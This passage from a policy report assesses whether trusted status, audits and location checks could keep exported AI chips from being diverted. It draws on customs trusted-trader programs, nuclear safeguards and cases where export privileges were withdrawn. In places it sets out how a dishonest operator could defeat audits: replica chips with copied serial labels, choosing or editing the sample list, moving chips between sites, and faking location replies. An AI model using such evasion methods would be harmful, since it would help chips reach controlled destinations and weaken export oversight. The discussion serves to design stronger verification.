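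CBP fixed much of this over the next few years. It wrote minimum security criteria for nearly every type of member, which led GAO to mark its 2005 recommendation on validation guidance as implemented. It increased its number of specialists from 41 to 156, and by the end of 2007 it had validated 79 percent of certified members. It also introduced the tiers, so that an importer received only limited benefits before a visit. Other members still received all available benefits as soon as they were certified, because CBP could not identify any more benefits to offer them later.

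For its 2008 review, GAO examined what happened during the visits by analyzing data on 419 validations, reading 25 of them in detail and interviewing 11 specialists. Visits lasted 4 to 12 hours. The specialist listened to the company explain its security, asked questions, read procedures and toured the site, but did not test anything. CBP considered testing impractical in a voluntary program that extended to other countries. A specialist could therefore confirm that a warehouse had a rule about visitors, but not that the rule kept strangers out.

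The specialists' questionnaire had between about 250 and more than 900 lines, and every answer defaulted to "no", so a later reader couldn't tell whether the company had failed an item or the specialist had skipped it. CBP could also promote a company that hadn't yet made required improvements, and it had no firm rule that anyone check later that the improvements had been made. CBP agreed to correct these faults, and GAO reported in 2017 that it had done so.

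CBP suspended or removed only 146 (2.3 percent) of the 6,290 members it had validated by the end of 2007. Among validated importers, 88 percent reached Tier 2 and 9 percent reached Tier 3. The high pass rate could mean that members had very good security or that a prearranged visit of a few hours was easy to pass. A high pass rate among data center operators would be just as ambiguous.

The Chinese government refused to let CBP visit sites in China, so CBP set up a pilot in which members could hire approved outside firms to validate their Chinese suppliers. By December 2007, 14 of the 304 eligible companies had expressed interest and one had gone through with it. Members disliked the cost and did not want to share business data with a third party. BIS could have similar trouble if a host government turned its inspectors away, although a data center operator that wants to keep importing chips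 has more at stake than an importer hoping for fewer inspections.

### Whether CBP examined members less

C-TPAT's main benefit is fewer examinations, and CBP has published several figures for the reduction. In its performance data, members' examination rates were 4.1 times lower than non-members' in fiscal year 2005, 3.4 times lower in 2006 and 3.5 times lower in 2007. According to a 2014 guide for members, CBP was about 3.5 times less likely to examine a Tier 2 company's goods on security grounds than a non-member's, and 9 times less likely to examine a Tier 3 company's. In a later budget document, the figure for member importers was 4 to 6 times.

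In its 2017 review, GAO tried to confirm the benefit with CBP data on air, truck, sea and rail cargo for fiscal years 2011 through 2015. In that data, members did not consistently have lower examination rates than non-members, and Tier 2 companies did not consistently have lower rates than Tier 1 companies. The program's director was surprised, and her staff found what seemed to be errors in the data or the formulas.

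More than 15 years after C-TPAT began, the auditors concluded that CBP's data were too unreliable to show whether it was examining members less. This undermines CBP's published ratios, but it doesn't show that members received no benefit.

CBP spent two years on repairs, and GAO closed the matter in March 2019, after CBP staff had corrected accounts that showed the wrong status for a member. This kind of error matters a lot in any system that lowers scrutiny automatically, because a suspended company still listed as trusted will keep receiving lighter scrutiny. A separate update in 2015 had scrambled some members' certification dates, and specialists who each handled 80 to 100 companies had to go through the files by hand. BIS would have far fewer operators to track, but each would have many sites, subsidiaries and tenants that change over time.

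The 2026 review gives no newer examination rates by tier. The 9-fold and 3.5-fold figures from 2014 are still the most specific ones for each tier, but they deserve little weight.

### Smuggling through trusted companies

Smugglers do use certified companies. GAO reported that in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, 480 C-TPAT members, about 4 percent of the total, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents. About half concerned drugs. In one, a trucking company was carrying marijuana along the northern border, and in another, an airline brought in khat, a controlled stimulant.

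CBP's staff log every member connected with an incident before they work out which of them, if any, was at fault, so being logged does not establish guilt. Customs brokers, who handle paperwork and may never see the cargo, were the largest group among the 480. A trucking company can be the smugglers' victim if someone hides a package in its trailer. The same caution would apply to a data center operator whose tenant or freight company had stolen the chips.

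Air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of members but accounted for about 60 percent of the recorded involvements in incidents. They move enormous amounts of cargo, and the review gives no rate per shipment, so their share doesn't show that they were careless. Hyperscalers would probably also account for a large share of incidents because of their size, while a small operator could go three years without one by luck.

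### What CBP did about the incidents

Under CBP's guidance, staff are supposed to carry out a post-incident analysis whenever an incident involves a member, to establish who was culpable and whether to suspend or remove anyone. Over those five years they carried out 35 of these analyses, fewer than 2 for every 100 incidents.

Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date and that, in practice, staff ask the member for more information and then decide whether the incident needs a full analysis. So CBP had something close to an alert discount that nobody had designed. Its staff often decided whether to investigate a trusted company based on information the company supplied. When GAO checked the records of five members, it found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate, with no further explanation.

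The officials also said they had not planned staff time for incidents, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any. People who spend their days helping companies qualify as trustworthy naturally think this way. It would be a bad attitude for whoever reviews alerts from trusted data centers, which is a reason to have a different office review alerts from the one that grants the status.

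In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in a case involving an airline in C-TPAT, and program staff recorded that they would not analyze the incident. The airline had 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident occurred the same day. By the end of September 2024, there had been 76 incidents since the reinstatement, and the available records show no further action against the airline.

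Some of those 117 incidents may have been minor, because around 2024 CBP began recording small trademark violations. An airline can also carry contraband without knowing it. But CBP didn't write down why it kept the airline in the program, so neither auditors nor its own managers can tell whether the decision was reasonable.

Overall, CBP's records show that it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent. GAO considered these records unreliable. Thirty of the 166 entries looked like duplicates, and 59 didn't give the type of incident. In 2005, officials said that a member involved in a seizure was supposed to lose its benefits and go to the front of the line for validation. CBP now decides case by case and first tries to help the company fix its security.

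One argument for leniency is that, as with validated end users, harsh punishment for every loss could lead companies to keep quiet. But there is little sign that leniency has made members much more candid. CBP couldn't say how many incidents members report about themselves, and the program's acting director thought self-reporting didn't happen often.

The auditors made six recommendations in January 2026, including written criteria for investigating and suspending members. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed to all six.

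### Firms checked less are caught less

Members account for half of US imports by value and were involved in only about 1 percent of security incidents. Together, these figures do not prove that vetting works.

The 1 percent figure can mislead, partly because about 81 percent of all the incidents involved express delivery companies, which carry huge numbers of small parcels. Without those incidents, the members' share could be as high as 5 percent. The count of members' incidents also omits those that field offices found or companies reported themselves. And half of imports by value may be a much smaller share of shipments.

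The more basic problem is detection bias, where a group can look safer because the authorities check it less. In this invented example, members and non-members are equally likely to carry contraband, and officers choose shipments at random and always find any contraband in the ones they check.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shipments with contraband | 100 | 100 |
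| Share that officers examine | 2% | 7% |
| Contraband shipments found | 2 | 7 |

The members appear to be 3.5 times as safe, and the whole difference comes from the examination rate.

Counting finds per examination corrects this, provided the examinations are random. They are random in the example, so officers find contraband in 0.1 percent of examinations in both groups, which is the right answer. If officers opened members' containers only after a tip, they would find contraband often, and members would look worse than they are. A fair comparison needs a random sample from each group, large enough to turn up some contraband.

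CBP keeps all shipments subject to random inspection. In October 2007 it also began comparing member importers' compliance rate with that of non-members. GAO's 2008 review lists the target, "no significant deviation", but no results. That target is oddly modest for a program that inspects members less because they are supposed to be safer.

Changes in what gets recorded can also distort incident counts. Members' recorded incidents roughly quadrupled between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, which CBP officials attributed to new categories in the log, including chemicals used to make fentanyl. The members themselves may not have changed. If BIS started counting unexplained repairs as incidents, for example, it would see the same kind of jump and would have to avoid treating it as a rise in theft.

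### Safer firms join

A second difficulty is selection bias, which would remain even in a perfect comparison of members with non-members. Companies choose whether to apply to C-TPAT, and one that already has good locks and careful hiring can join cheaply, while a careless one would have to spend a lot first.

Suppose 5,000 careful companies each have a 1 percent chance of a smuggling incident in a year, and 5,000 careless ones each have a 5 percent chance. If only the careful companies join, members will have one-fifth as many incidents as non-members, even though the program hasn't improved anyone's security.

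This is a serious objection to the claim that C-TPAT makes trade safer, but a weaker one to giving alerts different priorities. BIS would want to know which alerts are more likely to be real, and a status that attracts careful operators would help with that even if the vetting didn't change how they behave.

The signal gets weaker, however, as the status becomes more valuable. If the careless companies in the example joined too, without changing their ways, the rate among members would rise from 1 percent to 3 percent. Something like this may have happened in C-TPAT. In a University of Virginia survey of members, published in 2007, more than half of the non-importers who responded said they had joined because their business partners required it. The figure is rough, since only 29 percent of members answered. A company that joins to keep a customer isn't necessarily careful. Smugglers would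 also like their goods to travel with a trusted company.

The US-headquarters exclusion in the November 2026 chip rule doesn't involve this kind of selection, so better results from C-TPAT would do little to support it.

CBP could test whether membership improves security by randomly inspecting similar companies before and after some of them join. None of the four audits reports such a study. In 2008 the auditors observed that CBP had no measure of whether C-TPAT improved members' security, and in 2026 they were still asking for outcome-based goals and measures. After 24 years, it is not known whether C-TPAT members smuggle less than comparable companies, or whether joining makes any difference.

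### The Authorized Economic Operator

Most other trusted-trader programs follow the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) model, which the World Customs Organization set out in its 2005 framework of standards for secure trade. The European Union's version began in 2008 and now comes under its main customs law, the Union Customs Code.

An applicant for trusted-trader status in the EU must have no serious or repeated violations of customs and tax rules and no record of serious crimes connected with its business. It must also keep good commercial and transport records and be financially sound. There are two types of status, and a company can hold both. One gives access to simpler customs procedures and also requires professional competence. The other concerns security and also requires suitable protection of buildings, cargo and staff.

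The record-keeping criterion would matter most for chips. A company that can't quickly produce its repair records shouldn't have its alerts given lower priority, however solvent it is.

AEOs get fewer physical and document checks than other traders, and priority when customs does select their goods. Customs sometimes tells a company in advance that it has chosen a shipment for inspection, unless the warning could jeopardize the check. Advance notice helps an importer arrange trucks, but it would be risky in a data center, where a few days' warning could let a dishonest manager borrow boards from another site to fill the empty slots. National customs authorities can suspend the status while a company corrects a problem, and revoke it if the company doesn't.

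Countries can also agree to recognize each other's trusted traders. GAO reports that CBP had 19 such arrangements by July 2025, with partners including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Brazil. Each side accepts the other's validations and inspects the other's members less. Similar arrangements could help BIS where it has few inspectors, since Japanese officials could vet a data center in Osaka more easily than Americans could.

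The drawback is that the status is only as reliable as the agency that grants it. The title of the European Court of Auditors' Special Report 13/2023 on AEOs describes the scheme as a solid customs program with untapped potential and uneven implementation. If customs authorities under one EU law don't apply a status evenly, BIS should expect larger differences among governments with different laws and different relationships with China. BIS could accept another government's site visits to an operator as evidence and still decide for itself how to treat that operator's alerts.

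The European Commission's May 2023 customs reform proposal included a more ambitious status called "Trust and Check". A trader would give customs authorities real-time electronic access to data on the movement of its goods. In return, the most transparent traders could release goods into the EU market without active customs intervention.

This is a better model for chips than a periodic attestation, because the trusted company would have to reveal more than other companies do. An American hyperscaler under a similar scheme would run its location checks, connect its repair and disposal records to them, and let BIS query both at any time. BIS might then clear most alerts automatically. The scheme would still depend on honest records, since a company could forge a repair ticket even if BIS saw it in real time.

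### From cargo to chips

Some lessons from customs carry over easily. BIS should keep some randomly chosen full reviews for trusted operators, or it won't learn whether the trust is justified. It should set written rules for what happens after an unexplained loss, because CBP's staff gradually became lenient without them. It would also need an accurate, current list of which operators have the status and at which sites.

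BIS would also have fewer members to vet. C-TPAT's annual budget of $40.5 million comes to about $3,700 per member, which doesn't buy much vetting. With a tenth of that budget and only the ten or so data center applicants it once expected, BIS could spend roughly $400,000 a year on each. That would pay for long visits and testing, though each operator would be much harder to suspend than a trucking company.

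Chips are also easier to count than contraband. CBP never finds out how many packages of drugs it missed, so it can only guess at the true smuggling rate among members. BIS could keep a list of the serial numbers of the chips that went to an operator, pick some at random and ask to see those chips. That would give it an estimate of the operator's losses that did not depend on how many alerts it had investigated.

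A shipment normally goes through one customs check, at the border. Once CBP lets the goods into the country, it has usually lost its chance to inspect them. BIS, by contrast, could skip an alert in March and still investigate it in June, as long as the repair records exist.

But a chip can also be taken at any time. One that answers once a day goes through about 1,800 checks over a five-year working life, and someone could steal it after any of them. Unlike a trusted trader's good record, which covers many completed journeys, a data center's covers chips that are still there to steal. C-TPAT's four-year validation cycle would be far too slow, because an operator could pass a visit, fill a hall with new chips the following month, and retire most of them before the inspectors came back.

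## What audits and attestations can establish about a large fleet

Visits every few years are too infrequent for chips, so BIS would need better ways to check that an operator's chips are where the operator says they are. It has four main options: someone can count every chip, an outsider can check a random sample on site, the operator can sign an attestation, or servers can check the chips' locations continuously.

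| | Who performs it | What it covers | When it reveals a loss | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | Usually the operator's staff | Every chip, including those in storage | At the next count | Miscounts, forged labels, chips that move during the count |
| Random sample on site | BIS or an outside auditor | A few hundred or a few thousand chips | At the next visit | Misses small losses; fails if the operator influences the sample |
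| Attestation | The operator | Whatever the operator counted | When the operator finds the loss and admits it | Honest mistakes and lies |
| Continuous location checks | Servers run by the chipmaker or a government | Chips that are installed and online | Within a day, if checks are daily | False alerts, faked replies, no information about boxed chips |

The Chip Security Act amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives lists these methods as alternatives, but each misses losses that another could catch.

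### Full inventories and attestations

A full inventory gives the most complete picture of a fleet because it covers chips that are switched off, boxed or waiting for repair, but it is slow. If a two-person team needs two minutes to find a chip and compare its serial number with the register, counting 100,000 chips takes about 3,300 hours, or more than 400 working days. Twenty teams could finish in a month, but chips would move during the count, so the teams might count some twice and miss others.

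If the people counting misread or overlook one chip in 1,000, a count of 100,000 chips will show 100 discrepancies even when none are missing. An employee who has stolen 40 chips could hope that his employer will attribute the loss to counting errors. Management software can list every machine on the network in seconds, but a thief with access to the software may be able to edit the list.

An attestation is no more accurate than the count it is based on. An operator's letter stating that it can account for all 100,000 chips might be based on a month of scanning or on a spreadsheet that nobody has checked since the chips arrived. BIS could require the letter to include the count's method, date and number of discrepancies. An operator that reported 60 discrepancies and explained 57 of them would be more credible than one that reported none.

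### How many chips to sample

An auditor can learn a lot from far fewer chips. If a share *f* of the fleet is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is about (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the auditor needs that figure to be no more than 5 percent, which gives:

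*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

An auditor needs to check 299 chips to detect a 1 percent loss and 2,995 to detect a 0.1 percent loss. At two minutes per chip, the smaller sample takes about ten hours and the larger one about 100.

The formula doesn't include fleet size, which is convenient for the auditor but risky for BIS. A sample of 299 can detect a 1 percent loss in a fleet of 10,000 chips or a million, but 1 percent of a million chips is 10,000 chips, worth $400 million at $40,000 each. If BIS wants to detect the loss of 100 chips at any operator, it needs a sample of about 300 from the fleet of 10,000 and about 30,000 from the fleet of a million. If 40 chips are missing from a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 299 has only an 11 percent chance of including any of them.

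Even honest operators will often fail to produce a clean sample. If 0.5 percent of an operator's chips are away for repair or in the wrong rack, 78 percent of samples of 299 will include at least one of those chips. The formula gives only the chance of noticing that a chip is absent, so the auditor still has to decide whether to believe the operator's explanation.

The chance of detecting missing chips also depends on how the auditor spreads the sample across sites. Suppose an operator has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, and 1,000 chips are missing from one site. An auditor who draws 299 chips at random from across all ten sites has a 95 percent chance of finding the loss. If the auditor saves on travel by visiting only one randomly chosen site, the chance falls to 10 percent, even if they check every chip there.

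### How an operator can defeat a sample

The calculation assumes that every chip is equally likely to be sampled. If a dishonest operator picks the racks, the chance of finding a loss falls to zero no matter how many chips the auditor checks. The operator can also influence the sample less visibly by supplying the list the auditor draws from, since a thief can remove a stolen chip from that list by marking it as retired.

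The auditor needs a list of chips from a source other than the operator, such as the exporter's shipping records, and proof of disposal for any chip no longer on site. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They point out that BIS's existing license and export records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now.

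Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. If nine out of ten fakes fool the auditor, a 1 percent loss is as hard to find as a 0.1 percent loss, and the auditor must sample 2,995 chips instead of 299. If every fake passes, no sample size will reveal the loss. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. Powering up the chip and running a signed integrity check is a stronger test but slower, so an auditor could scan 3,000 labels and run the signed check on a random 300 of those chips.

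Finally, a sample covers only the day it is taken, so it cannot reveal chips that leave afterward. An operator with two sites could also sell 500 chips from one and refill its racks from the other before the auditor arrives. The auditor could detect this by recording serial numbers at both sites or by sending teams to both on the same day.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to sample chips without visiting the data center. BIS would name a few random serial numbers, and the operator would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. The operator couldn't choose the chips, and the deadline would make it hard to bring one back from China in time. If BIS requested 25 chips a month from a fleet that was missing 1 percent, it would name a missing chip after four months on average. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize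 a replica. An auditor could also tour the site by live video and tell staff which racks to open, but an operator could substitute AI-generated video.

### What location checks add

Continuous checks cover the time between visits. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. That is cheap compared with sending people to count chips. BIS would still need physical counts for chips that aren't yet online.

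*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates delay-based tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the location estimate by combining delays from several servers, and suggests adding data from internet providers when chips are near a border with a controlled country. The 20- and 50-mile estimates given earlier are still the most concrete figures.

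Location checks can also miss a diverted chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could take over one of the servers or use private fiber to shorten the delay. A private line can be faster than the ordinary internet, though not faster than light travels in fiber, so a system calibrated to ordinary internet delays could place a chip closer to the server than it is.

There doesn't seem to be a published false-alert rate for a large fleet. The nearest evidence concerns hardware failures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. The rate is rough because it rests on only about five replacements a year.

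At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or slightly more than one a day. If each removed chip stayed on the register for three weeks, about 26 chips would be silent on any given day for this reason alone. A system that raised a new alert for every failed daily check would produce about 26 alerts a day, though only about one would be for a newly removed chip. BIS should therefore open one case per silent chip and keep it open until someone explains the silence.

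### Scheduled and short-notice visits

The Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that this would allow visits on predictable dates, giving operators time to move incriminating items. The objection is sound, because a thief who has sold 500 chips would need convincing replacements for only one day a year if he knew the audit date, but every day if the auditor could come at any time.

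Random visits can take longer than scheduled ones to find a loss. Suppose BIS visits each site once a year on average. With fixed annual dates, a loss that happens on a random day goes unnoticed for six months on average. If a visit is equally likely on every day, however recent the last one was, the average wait is twelve months, because some sites go two or three years without a visit. BIS would do better to combine a fixed annual inventory, which limits the time between checks, with random visits, which make a loss harder to hide.

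Even 48 hours' notice is too much if the operator has another site a few hours' drive away. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that before an inspection the operator upload its inventory, a rack map and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Requesting these documents would reveal that a visit was coming, so operators should keep them on file with BIS at all times. The auditor could then name the chosen serial numbers after entering the building.

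Nuclear inspectors use "mailbox" declarations, in which a plant operator electronically files time-stamped records of its activities that it can't take back. A data center could file its chip register this way every night. An auditor who arrived unannounced would compare the racks with the previous night's file, so a dishonest manager would have no chance to correct the register first.

### How nuclear inspectors treat a good record

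The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has long eased inspections for countries that have earned its confidence.

IAEA (2014) sets out the criteria for the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. After sufficient checks, the agency must have found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities, and it must have dealt with every anomaly it came across. The agency reconsiders the conclusion every year.

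In 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), 71 of the 75 were under integrated safeguards, the lighter inspection arrangement that the conclusion makes possible. Nearly half the candidates had not yet qualified, so the status is probably more informative than C-TPAT membership, which nearly every validated company kept in the program's early years.

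Integrated safeguards allow fewer and less intensive routine inspections and make more use of random and short-notice ones. At power reactors, for example, inspectors can verify spent fuel about once a year instead of every three months. The IAEA's standard criteria express inspection intensity as a 90, 50 or 20 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

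BIS could set similar targets. An auditor would need to sample 230 chips for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss, 69 for a 50 percent chance and 23 for a 20 percent chance. If BIS cut a trusted operator's routine sample from 230 chips to 69, it would know that its chance of detecting such a loss had fallen from 90 to 50 percent. BIS would also need to decide what size of loss matters. The IAEA looks for a fixed amount of material, roughly what a country might need for one bomb, so its target doesn't loosen as a country's stock grows.

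The inspection effort saved by the broader conclusion is hard to estimate. In 2014 the 53 countries under integrated safeguards held 75 percent of all safeguarded material, but inspecting them used only about 50 percent of the IAEA's safeguards budget. The 55 countries with only a comprehensive agreement held 2 percent of the material and used more than 20 percent of the budget. This comparison overstates the saving, because material is cheaper to inspect when much of it is in one place, and an inspector has to fly even to a country with one small reactor.

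More recent gains look modest. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had developed or revised its inspection plans for 45 countries with the broader conclusion. For almost all of these countries, the expected number of field activities per year fell or stayed the same.

The IAEA still promises to follow up anomalies "in a timely manner" in countries that have the broader conclusion. In chip tracking, the equivalent would be to check smaller routine samples of trusted operators' chips but investigate their silent chips as quickly as anyone else's. This promise is easier for the IAEA to keep, because it probably has far fewer anomalies to investigate than BIS would have alerts.

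The IAEA also bases its effort on what a country could do, without judging its intentions. It inspects more often and more intensively where a country could obtain weapons material quickly, even if that country has the broader conclusion. BIS could likewise audit a site more often if the site held thousands of the newest chips near a known smuggling route, regardless of who ran it.

Critics say that outsiders can't easily tell whether the lighter inspections are enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington think tank, complained that the IAEA's annual implementation reports included less and less technical information about whether inspections met their goals. Others see politics in the system. In an interview in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf noted that much of the momentum behind integrated safeguards came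 from the United States. He also said that governments, often on condition of anonymity, give the agency intelligence it can't independently verify. The EU, by contrast, supports integrated safeguards to make inspections more efficient and effective.

BIS would attract more suspicion if it gave American companies lighter audits and kept its reasons secret. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing each tier's detection targets and how often its auditors met them.

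### Who chooses and pays the auditor

BIS doesn't have enough staff to inspect every large fleet, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors. No accreditation system exists yet. If each operator chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a financial reason to overlook missing chips.

Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 a year from an operator and expects to keep the contract for ten years. It might lose $5 million in future fees by reporting that 40 chips are missing. If BIS rechecks a tenth of all audits, always discovers a concealed loss in those it rechecks, and withdraws an accreditation worth $20 million when it does, the expected penalty for hiding the loss is $2 million, so the firm would make more money by staying quiet. BIS would have to recheck more than a quarter of audits to change that.

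Changing who hires the auditor would be cheaper. Operators could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and BIS could randomly assign an accredited firm to each visit. A firm would then not risk losing a contract with the operator by reporting missing chips, and rechecking one audit in ten would usually be enough. BIS would also have to stop audit firms from selling compliance advice to the same operators, since a firm that reported missing chips could otherwise lose consulting fees. It would have to recheck audits within days, because an auditor could otherwise claim that the chips had moved after the visit.

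Independent payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. The operator's staff still escort the auditor, open the racks and produce the repair tickets.

### Recording alerts that nobody investigates

BIS can check an auditor's report against location records, provided that neither the auditor nor the operator can change the records. Suppose an auditor reports that all 20,000 chips at a site were present on March 1, but 40 have not replied to a location check since January. BIS could send someone back to test those 40 chips. If the operator had muted the alerts and nobody had kept a record, BIS would have no reason to doubt the audit.

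The records also make audits much more efficient. Suppose someone has stolen 40 chips from a fleet of 100,000, and 200 chips in the fleet are silent, including 32 of the stolen ones. If the auditor picks 20 silent chips at random and insists on seeing each one or solid proof of where it went, the sample has about a 97 percent chance of including a stolen chip. A random sample of 299 chips from the whole fleet would have an 11 percent chance.

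An alert discount that deletes these records would therefore weaken the audits that are supposed to justify it, and the operator's audits would stay clean partly because of the discount.

BIS can avoid this if muting an alert means only that no analyst has to respond to it. The system would still record the chip's serial number, the time, the server, the delay, the result of the signed integrity check and any explanation the operator gave. At 200 bytes per check, daily records for 100,000 chips would take up about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. BIS or another outside body should hold a copy and keep it longer than the longest gap between audits. The default retention period of 365 days in NVIDIA's service would be too short if auditors came every two years. The system should keep successful replies too, because investigators who learn of a new way to fake a location will want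 to search for earlier uses of it.

Avellar and Grunewald envisage location checks as a first step, with anomalies leading to a video or on-site inspection. If BIS stopped responding to individual alerts from trusted operators, it would need another way to decide where to send auditors. It could compare the share of silent chips at every trusted site each quarter, then audit the sites with the highest shares and a few others chosen at random. The random audits are necessary because a thief who could fake replies would not raise a site's share of silent chips.

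## Cases in which trusted status was withdrawn or trust was questioned

Audits and location records protect chips only if someone acts on them. Governments and suppliers have sometimes had reason to doubt a company they had exempted from closer checks. Their responses, and how quickly they came, can help predict what BIS might do if a trusted data center operator started losing chips.

Two cases concern the VEU program itself, one in 2007–08 and one in 2025. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and Super Micro, an American server maker, figure in more recent smuggling investigations. Neither company is known to have held trusted status from the US government, so their cases provide evidence about how investigations proceed but little evidence about government vetting.

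### The first validated end users in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created the VEU program that June, relaxing controls on companies the bureau trusted. The same rule tightened controls on other companies by putting new limits on goods that could help China's military.

Trust depended on a company's record. *Securing our Exports to China*, a defense of the new rules, described the beneficiaries as Chinese companies that had used American goods responsibly. In October 2007 Commerce named the first five, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker; Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, another chipmaker; and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which made aircraft components.

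Doubts surfaced within three months, without any company being caught diverting goods. In January 2008, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* argued that two of the five companies were too risky to trust. Hua Hong NEC's owner supplied electronics to the Chinese military, according to a wire report that Export Law Blog relayed, and one of BHA's owners was a state company that built military aircraft. BHA's other owners were the American companies Boeing and Hexcel.

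The Wisconsin Project wanted Commerce to suspend the program while GAO investigated it, and then to start reviewing what candidates' affiliates did. Representative Edward Markey wrote to ask Commerce whether it had relaxed controls unwisely. Both raised fair questions about the vetting. A parent company with military customers is a reason to inspect a plant more often, but it doesn't show that any equipment has left the plant.

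GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) examined whether Commerce could find out if equipment had left, and found that it mostly could not. Unlike licensed shipments, VEU shipments did not require a check after delivery, as eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* reported. The companies had agreed to let American officials review their records and visit their sites, but Commerce had not settled with the Chinese government how those visits would work. The companies' consent would be of little use if the government refused to admit the inspectors. China had asked Commerce not to approve any more companies until the two sides agreed on terms, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*.

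Commerce "roundly rejected" the report, in eWeek's words. In December 2008, 14 months after Commerce named the five companies, The Washington Times (2008) still described them as designated but reported that tighter rules were coming.

The U.S. government granted the privilege before it had secured the inspections that were supposed to justify it. BIS could make the same mistake with data centers if it gave an operator's alerts lower priority before the host government had agreed to unannounced visits. Little was at stake during those months, because by June 2008 only one of the three approved semiconductor companies had received any goods under the program. For the same reason, the episode can't show whether vetted companies behave well.

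Vetting results also go out of date. In December 2020 Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List because of its alleged ties to China's military. The Wisconsin Project had not singled out SMIC in 2008. SMIC's owners, its customers and Chinese policy had 13 years to change after BIS first approved the company. A data center operator could change much faster, for example if it were sold.

### Chip plants that lost their status in 2025

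In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. This threatened plants in China owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies, because the plants need a steady supply of American tools and parts. BIS first gave those companies temporary permission, then VEU status in 2023 and 2024. This trust depended largely on who owned the plants and on American relations with the owners' home governments.

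On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix. It also withdrew the status of a plant in Dalian that was still listed under Intel's name, although Intel had sold it to SK hynix. The formal notice appeared on September 2 and took effect 120 days later, on December 31. BIS told TSMC separately that its Nanjing plant would also lose its status on December 31.

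BIS described the status as a loophole that let a few foreign companies import equipment without licenses while their competitors, including American ones, needed them. It did not accuse any of these companies of misconduct. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansions or technology upgrades. It expected the change to add about 1,000 license applications a year.

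In late December the United States approved annual licenses that covered Samsung and SK hynix for 2026, and TSMC announced one for its Nanjing plant on January 1. The plants never had to stop, but the companies lost their open-ended permission and must renew the licenses every year.

BIS is willing to revoke the status of companies as large as Samsung and SK hynix, but it gave them four months' notice and a replacement that kept their factories running. The two companies make a large share of the world's memory chips, and a sudden cutoff would have hurt phone and server makers everywhere. It is unclear from this case whether BIS would act as firmly against a company of that size if it did suspect diversion, or would again look for a gentler remedy.

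Four months' notice would also be far too long for a data center under suspicion, because a dishonest operator could use the time to remove chips from its storeroom. A data center needs less notice than a chip plant, since it can run on its existing chips for years, while a plant may have to cut production soon after it stops receiving parts and service. BIS could therefore stop new shipments to a suspect data center immediately and leave its working machines alone.

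The 2025 withdrawals may also have weakened the threat of revocation. An operator that expects to lose its status anyway when the next administration changes policy has less to lose by misbehaving. And if BIS withdraws status from well-behaved companies for policy reasons, outsiders can't treat a withdrawal as a warning about the company. BIS could fix the second problem by stating publicly, for each withdrawal, whether it alleges misconduct.

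### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed's trusted standing came from its supplier, NVIDIA, and its website describes it as an NVIDIA Cloud Partner. The company was called 7Road International until March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites Bloomberg's finding that it grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its purchases at more than 136,000 processors.

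Most of the dates come from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, published by the Department of Justice (2026), and from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Two press accounts fill some of the gaps. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting, and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes The New York Times.

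| Date | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
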